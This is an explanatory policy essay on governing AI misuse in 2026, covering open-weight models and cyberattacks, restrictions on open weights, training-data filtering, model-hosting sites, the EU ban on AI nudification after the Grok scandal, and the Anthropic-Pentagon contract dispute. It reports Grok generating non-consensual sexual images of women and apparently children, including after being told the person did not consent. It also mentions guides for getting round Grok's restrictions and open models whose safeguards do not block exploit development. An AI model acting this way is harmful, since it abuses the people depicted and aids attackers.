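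### What has changed in cybersecurity since 2024

In their low estimate for vulnerability finding, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers. In the summer of 2026, people investigating a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, found that they lacked this advantage. Commercial frontier models blocked their logs, which were full of real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines, as Willison recounts. They used it to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web. Open weights gave them the access that Kapoor and colleagues had assumed defenders would have, though trusted access to a closed model could have done the same if they had already had it.

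The assumption about investment also looks weaker. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview in a single release. But by late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. A well-funded browser team can benefit from a bug-finding model, but a volunteer with many unrepaired flaws may be worse off once attackers have one too. Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI currently favours attackers in software security and may do so for some time.

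Open models have also become more capable. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The benchmark measures how far a model progresses from reaching vulnerable code to running commands of the attacker's choice. In 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest comparison models reached it in 20 on average.

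This gap shows how much more the closed models can do, but it is a poor measure of marginal risk. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's own safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. An attacker without privileged access must choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that helps, so K3 may add more to the attacker's abilities than the scores suggest.

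The marginal risk from open models in cybersecurity is therefore no longer clearly low, although nobody has measured it well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release is not enough, because users can later retrain the model, and it recommends deciding in advance what should trigger new tests.

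### The dispute over restricting open weights

Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. Zhipu cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Krikorian argued that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. By July, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

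Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

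The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders therefore need models of similar ability. They also say that openness lets more people look for weaknesses in a model, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Their other reasons are commercial, including lower prices and not depending on one provider.

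Anthropic did not sign. In a post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

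Amodei disagrees with the letter about who gains from broad access. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' main example is cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Each side uses the field that best supports its case, and both may be right about their own example, in which case a single rule for all open models would be wrong for one of the two fields.

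Critics suspect Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, and others warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The technology site Techdirt (2026) argues that if tests can detect dangerous capabilities regardless of how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds no safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. It also expects compulsory testing to become paperwork that only large companies can afford.

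The point about distillation is mostly fair, since Amodei argues for the crackdown on the grounds of competition with China rather than misuse. But if distillation helps open models catch up sooner, restricting it would give defenders more time. The cost of testing would depend on the threshold. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, but a small company close to the frontier would still have to pay. He also accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, which is the least certain part of his plan.

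The time open models take to match closed ones limits what any American restriction can achieve. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open ones, have historically lagged by six months to a year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Rescorla concludes that restricting open models cannot keep them from criminals, because capable ones are already in circulation, and that protection has to come downstream.

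### More urgent for some knowledge, less useful for general skills

When weights are open, trained refusal protects less against determined attackers, who can remove it or choose a model that was never trained to refuse much. Data filtering becomes more urgent, because it is the only model-level control in this comparison that lasts through substantial retraining. Developers also have to decide on filtering before training begins, long before anyone knows how dangerous the finished model will be.

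Filtering training data works far better against some kinds of misuse than others. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which it failed to make models reliably less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests. They suspect it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Technical details about dangerous viruses may be facts of this kind. The skill of finding flaws in software probably isn't, because models learn it from the same code and manuals that teach them to program. Similarly, a model that can write office emails can write the text of a phishing email.

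This fits the disagreement between Amodei and the letter's signatories. In biology, defence is slowest and openness is hardest to justify, but the evidence for filtering is also strongest. In cybersecurity, filtering is less promising, but defenders can use the same models to repair their systems. A developer could therefore publish a model that is good at programming and poor at virology, and keep an unfiltered version for vetted laboratories.

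Filtering would offer protection only as long as every developer with a comparable model did it. If one of them published an unfiltered model, attackers would use that one, and the filters on the others would stop very little. Filtering might still delay attackers, which would help if governments used the time to improve screening of DNA orders.

### Sites that host downloadable models

Most people get open models from a hosting site, so its staff can sometimes act when the developer can't or won't. Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe an early case in *Moderating model marketplaces*. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained an open language model called GPT-4chan on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful board on the website 4chan. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

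Hugging Face had no policy for this kind of case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people use it with one click. The staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used GPT-4chan to study or detect abusive language.

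Gorwa and Veale explain why the usual rules for online content fit models badly. Like an uploaded file, a model can contain illegal or copyrighted material, which it memorised in training. It can also produce an unlimited amount of new material, so leaving one model online may do far more damage than leaving up one image. In early 2024, neither the main laws on online platforms nor those on AI squarely covered the sites that host models, and these sites largely made their own rules.

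A hosting site can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, ask users to apply before downloading, scan uploads automatically or remove a model. None of these measures reaches copies that people already have. Kapoor and colleagues note that licence terms are hard to enforce and that users can share models directly. UK AISI still sees some value in removal, because it slows the model's spread and gives the developer a chance to offer a safer replacement.

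Staff at a site that hosts models can judge a model adapted for one task more easily than a general one. The "intended purpose" test from European product law works poorly for general-purpose models, but it is workable for a model that someone has tuned to depict a particular actress undressed. Kimi K3 has no single intended purpose, and removing it would affect every programmer who relies on it. A general model without its trained refusals is harder to judge, because criminals want one, but so might investigators like those at Hugging Face, who needed a model that would read an attacker's commands.

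Civitai, a fast-growing site for image models, had to make such decisions often. Gorwa and Veale report that its users were making large numbers of non-consensual sexual images with the tools it offered. Kapoor and colleagues thought that action against models tuned to make such images was feasible and warranted, even though the general image models they are built on can run on a phone or laptop.

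## Sexual images of real people: Grok and the European ban

Civitai's users had to find or tune a suitable model to digitally undress a particular woman. By the end of 2025, users of the social network X only had to reply to her photograph with a request. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, edited the picture and posted the result publicly. Such an image is abusive because the person in it never agreed to it. The photograph doesn't show whether she agreed, and a stalker can upload the same photograph with the same request as a consenting couple.

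### The images and the missing controls

The photographs were ordinary ones people had posted online. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the victims. Vergnolle reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that a short prompt let users alter images to show children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes suffering physical harm.

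Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Grok produced roughly 4.6 million images on X over 11 days from 29 December, and the group classified a random sample of 20,000 of them. About 65% were sexualised, which implies some 3 million overall, and about 0.5% were sexualised and appeared to show children. The estimate of 23,000 is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so not every image would meet a legal definition of abuse material. Even if the true figure were half as large, Grok would have produced about 1,000 such images of children a day.

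A lawsuit accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. If that is true, xAI failed at the earliest control, which is filtering the training data. Removing that material might not have been enough, because an image model that has learned what naked adults and clothed children look like can combine the two. A developer can avoid this by removing all nudity from the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2, but xAI advertised a "spicy" mode for its image generator.

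Later controls were also weak. According to another complaint, xAI did not build "industry-standard guardrails". The team responsible for preventing major harms reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. xAI's usage policy for accounts banned pornographic depictions of real people, but Grok carried out requests for them anyway.

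On 7 January Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors, according to *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026). Two days later X let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's public account. Requiring payment reduces the number of users and gives police a record to trace, but paying does not give anyone the right to digitally undress a stranger. People who did not pay could also still use the separate Grok app and website.

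On 14 January X said that it had stopped Grok's public account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user. This restriction suited the problem better because it depended on the image requested rather than on the customer. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month found that the public account no longer produced such images in large numbers. In private conversations, however, the chatbot still made them in most of the reporters' attempts, even after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent, which is information a model usually lacks.

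In June, Wired found that Grok's own website still hosted dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the January restrictions were also circulating openly.

X was unusually well placed to prevent this because it held the original photograph, the public request, the edited image and any protest that the woman in it posted underneath. A phishing email written with a model, by contrast, leaves the provider's systems and arrives in an inbox that another company runs.

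The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk. Across the reports, X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph somebody else uploads.

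Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January but had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

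### What the European ban says

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December. The first bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It has a narrow exception for activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations and tests of whether a system complies.

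A provider can breach the ban in two ways. The first is to sell or release a system intended to make such material, like an app advertised for undressing people. The second applies whatever the system's purpose, if its design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse the provider observes or others report.

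Capability alone is therefore not a breach. Under the regulation's recitals, which explain how to read it, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. A general-purpose system falls under the ban because undressing people is a foreseeable use of it, unless it has adequate safeguards. This avoids a weakness in the Act's older definition of misuse, which depends on the purpose the provider declares. Even if xAI described Grok as a tool for conversation and art, it would still have to prevent people from using it to undress others.

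The regulation leaves open where the safeguards should go. Its examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a way for people to report images. A ban on one use can therefore influence how a company trains a general-purpose model, but it does not require changes to the model if other controls work well enough.

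Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. OpenAI and Google, for example, block prompts that ask for a naked picture of a person, although researchers have got round these blocks (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). The standard will change as the industry does, so a competitor that develops a better safeguard raises what regulators can expect of every company. Under Anthropic's uplift comparison, by contrast, a competitor with weak safeguards gives other companies a reason to relax theirs.

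If the ban had applied in January, xAI would have struggled to defend Grok's nude images. They were foreseeable, users could produce them repeatedly without modifying anything, and rival companies already had safeguards against them. But the ban would have allowed the edits that put women in bikinis, because it excludes realistic pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. X's earlier block on revealing clothing was broader. Many of the 3 million images in the January estimate may therefore fall outside the ban.

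### Who has to obey it

The ban also covers deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system, but only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate would therefore not normally breach the ban, although the app's provider would. He may still have committed a crime under national law. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decisions, supported the rule for providers because national laws on digital sexual violence still vary widely across the EU.

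Köver explains that someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open-weight model becomes responsible for the altered version as if it were a new system. This protects the original developer from liability for everything strangers do with the model. AlgorithmWatch had warned that such liability could paralyse open research. It is less clear what counts as "significant technical modification". Deleting a few lines of code was enough to switch off Stable Diffusion's early filter. If that is a minor change, the developer should have foreseen it and may be liable. If it is a significant one, the developer can publish a fragile filter and leave the liability to whoever removes it.

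The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban together. The Commission also has the powers of a market regulator over AI embedded in a very large platform, as Grok is in X. Its first source of evidence about such a system is the platform's own risk assessment. X left Grok out of its assessment, but the AI Office can still investigate.

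The ban is harder to enforce against small sites. On 3 December, a day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, but a site outside Europe with no European staff or bank account has little reason to pay a European fine. The Commission therefore also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding such apps.

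*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) shows why these intermediaries matter. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated sexual image online at the time. For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. There may be no manipulated image until a visitor follows the link, and the page's owner may not provide any AI system. Shultz and colleagues want EU rules to cover such pages and to require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

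### Removal under the US Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, regulates the publication of intimate images rather than the tools used to make them. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a realistic fake. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, with an exception for matters of public concern. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for US state lawmakers, says that the Act lets victims sue the publisher, but the Act contains no such right.

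| Case | EU ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| A site sells an undressing tool, and a customer keeps the image to himself | the site's provider is in breach | does not apply |
| A user gets round a chatbot's strong safeguards and posts a nude image | the chatbot's provider is not in breach if it corrects the weakness | the user may be guilty, and the platform must remove the image on request |
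| A woman agrees to the making of an image, and her former partner posts it without asking | does not apply | the partner may be guilty, and the platform must remove the image on request |
| A user posts an edited picture of a colleague in a bikini | does not apply | does not apply |

In the third case, the European ban depends on whether the person shown agreed to the making of the image, while the American law depends on whether they agreed to its publication.

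A removal rule has a great advantage over a safeguard in the model because the request comes from the person who knows whether she consented. But she has to find the image first, and others may have copied it before the platform acts. A platform with 48 hours to decide may also remove lawful pictures after a false complaint. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that preventive rules are more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, though they risk covering too much. It adds that the burden of responding afterwards falls first on victims. This argument for prevention applies well to sexual images, because the woman shown cannot make people forget what they have seen.

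Laws against the tool and deadlines for removing images would work better together. According to Shultz and colleagues, EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing these images, while British rules, like the American ones, now allow 48 hours. Victims in the EU therefore have a law against the tool, but no guarantee that images will be removed quickly when the tool's safeguards fail.

### Why refusing everyone costs less than it does for email

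Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was worth refusing all nudes but not all emails, and Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff explains why. In the earlier example, the threshold for refusing every email was a factor of 9,999 because almost everyone who asks for an email is honest.

Requests to undress an identifiable person in an uploaded photograph come from a very different group. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 such requests lack the person's consent. Refusing them all stops 900 misuses and blocks 100 legitimate uses, so refusal is worthwhile if the average misuse does more than one-ninth as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. If only 100 requests lack consent, that threshold rises to 9 times. If half of the users who lack consent get the image from another tool after being refused, refusal prevents only half as much harm, and the thresholds double to two-ninths and 18 times. A fake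 nude that a woman's colleagues may see easily does enough harm to exceed all of these thresholds.

A developer can also refuse fewer requests than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A model can often detect whether a picture is realistic and whether it reveals intimate parts, so it can refuse to undress people in photographs while still drawing fictional nudes or explaining anatomy. It may mistake an invented face for a real one and refuse the request, but the user loses little if he can ask for a drawing instead.

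Some uses are legitimate. An adult performer may want to edit her own pictures, a couple may both agree to an image, and a surgeon may want to show a patient how a breast reconstruction would probably look. The European ban allows all of these with the consent of the person depicted. As an exception, it also allows medical use when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. A block on revealing clothing, like the one X introduced, could also stop a shop from showing a customer how a swimsuit would look on her.

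A general chatbot can leave most of this work to specialised services that check consent. Under the European Union's regulation, a service intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Such a service could ask for a live selfie and compare it with the photograph to confirm that the user is the person pictured. If the photograph showed someone else, the service would have to contact that person directly. This would be slow and would create sensitive records, but it could be manageable because few people need the service, whereas nobody could run a similar check on every office email.

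### Consent instead of motive

The definition of this kind of misuse need not include intent to harm. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the ban through the European Parliament, said that undressing apps affect women "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them", but the text he helped to pass requires no such purpose. A man may use an app to undress a colleague in a photograph for his own pleasure, wish her no harm and never show anyone the image. His act would be misuse under a definition based on consent, but not under one that requires intent to harm. Some people will doubt that she is harmed if she never finds out, and the American law does not apply until somebody publishes the image. His motive would not settle that disagreement about what counts as harm.

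Blame still depends on a weaker kind of intent, which is whether the user meant to make or publish such an image. If a user asks a model to brighten a holiday photograph and the result exposes his sister's body, the image wrongs her, but the fault lies with the system and he has not misused it. Misuse here means deliberately making or publishing a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person without her consent. The request usually shows that the user wants such an image. It doesn't matter that the model cannot discover his reasons, because they have no bearing on whether this is misuse.

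This definition applies equally to novices and experts, and it does not change when a competitor releases a better model. Institutions can still disagree about which images are intimate. A realistic fake of someone's bare buttocks falls under the European ban but not, by itself, under the American definition. Editing a Muslim woman's headscarf out of a photograph may humiliate her without breaching either law.

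## Who decides what counts as misuse: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about who should decide whether using a model for mass surveillance is misuse. A woman can say whether she agreed to an edited photograph of herself, but nobody can ask millions of people one by one whether they agree to surveillance, so someone has to decide on their behalf.

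### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of what followed. Anthropic had written a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

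In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI services contracts include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

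Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, mainly on technical grounds. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to power them. He opposed mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and offered to help with the transition.

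The two objections deserve different weight. A developer probably knows better than its customer how often the model makes mistakes, so the limit on weapons is like a manufacturer's warning about what its product can safely do. Anthropic has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose and that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority for such a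 broad ban. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. It covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

The official justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was the data company Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon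 that Anthropic did not object to that use. On the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with believing that Anthropic was likely to sabotage military operations.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. The central term, given in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, OpenAI nevertheless said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI also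 criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | a usage policy written for the Pentagon | all lawful purposes |
| Mass domestic surveillance | prohibited | a stated red line, alongside permission for all lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | no independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control |
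| How the provider can check | it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts | it runs the model in the cloud with its own classifiers |

The clause on weapons is weaker than the red line. In the longer version quoted by a forum commenter called piker, it applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That policy is mainly Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, asked whether the contract could lock in the existing rules. The contract cites the directive's January 2023 version for the requirement to test autonomous systems, but its wording on human control specifies no version or date. So if the Pentagon stops requiring human control in some case, and no statute or regulation requires it either, the clause no longer seems to prohibit that use.

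The Decoder reported that people were asking why the Pentagon had accepted restrictions from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. The wording partly explains this, since OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard and Anthropic did not. Fear that a supplier would interrupt an operation is a poor explanation, because OpenAI's arrangement gave the Pentagon more reason to worry about that. OpenAI runs its model itself and can update the classifiers around it, while Anthropic delivered a finished model and could no longer monitor it.

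### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case concerned a 2010 statute on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the statute covers covert acts and does not apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms.

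Much of the government's technical case had failed by then. According to the district court in California, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had it. The government instead argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, and officials had tied that distrust to the company's statements in the press. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. She also noted that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

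The D.C. Circuit appeals court was reviewing a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 procurement law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, partly because the country was in active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

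On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour when it trained each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception and subversion. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

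The designation under the 2010 law is therefore void, but the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither court had to decide whether the two uses that Anthropic prohibited would be misuse.

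### The June memorandum

On 5 June, between the hearing and the rulings, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on for missions. They must also ensure that no one can disable or degrade such a system, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

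This clause addresses a real need, because a unit that plans a mission around a model cannot safely lose it halfway through. A week later, the government's own order against Fable 5 showed how suddenly customers can lose a model they do not host.

The clause's scope is less clear. It could cover only technical power, such as a remote switch, which Anthropic's contractual limits did not give the company, or it could cover any restriction on use, on the grounds that any restriction "prevents use". Breaking Defense read it broadly, describing the memorandum as an order to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The memorandum itself directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts where they are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers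 for up to a year, and Breaking Defense suggested that one could cover Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was already using.

OpenAI's classifiers may also conflict with the clause, because a classifier that blocks an analyst's request during a mission prevents use, and OpenAI can update it. Officials can approve the classifier in advance if the words about government knowledge and approval apply to the whole clause. If those words apply only to modifications, the clause bars a supplier from keeping any power to block use, even with the government's consent.

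The memorandum also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The update could also change what OpenAI's contract allows, even if the contract isn't renegotiated.

On surveillance, the memorandum forbids only what is "unauthorized or unlawful", so it still permits the purchase of personal records, a practice that worried Amodei. EPIC, a privacy organisation, dismissed the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The assurances are weak in one respect, because the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting them but gives nobody a right to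 enforce them in court.

### Policy, law or authority

If a usage policy defines misuse, the provider decides which terms to offer, but both sides must agree to change a signed contract. The same act can then be misuse by one customer and acceptable use by another, as Anthropic's permission for offensive cyber operations shows. Without waiting for legislators, the provider can also forbid a lawful use that many people think is harmful. But the Pentagon could take the forbidden work to another supplier.

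Anthropic also had almost no way to check compliance. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. Anthropic might have learned of a breach only through a leak or a contractor's remark. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about one operation, the Pentagon cited the question as evidence of a security risk.

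Someone also has to interpret a policy. Suppose counterintelligence officers buy the phone locations of 400,000 people in one city to find out who a foreign spy has met. Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence and opposes mass domestic surveillance, and this search seems to be both. According to Michael, Anthropic's representatives said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Amodei said in March that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas" and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. That is true in clear cases, but if Anthropic granted an exception by phone during an operation, it would be making an operational decision.

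Law has the advantage of binding every supplier and the government itself. Congress can change a statute, and courts can interpret it in public, even when officials would prefer otherwise. In classified work, congressional committees and inspectors with security clearances are better placed to look for violations than a company that cannot see the prompts, although they depend on what agencies show them. But a definition based on law excludes harms that the law permits. Members of both parties in Congress have opposed the government's purchase of Americans' records, and the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the appeals court about the breadth of the government's data collection and the dangers of applying AI to it. Under the lawful-use standard, the practice still does not count as misuse until the law changes.

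Whether a use is lawful and whether the customer has authority to order it are different standards, although Hegseth's phrase "every lawful purpose" tends to merge them. An official may have authority to order something under rules his own department wrote. Much of the rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon, as the customer, can change the definition and also checks its own compliance. Members of the public who object to a use the Pentagon has authorised have to persuade the Pentagon, Congress or a court.

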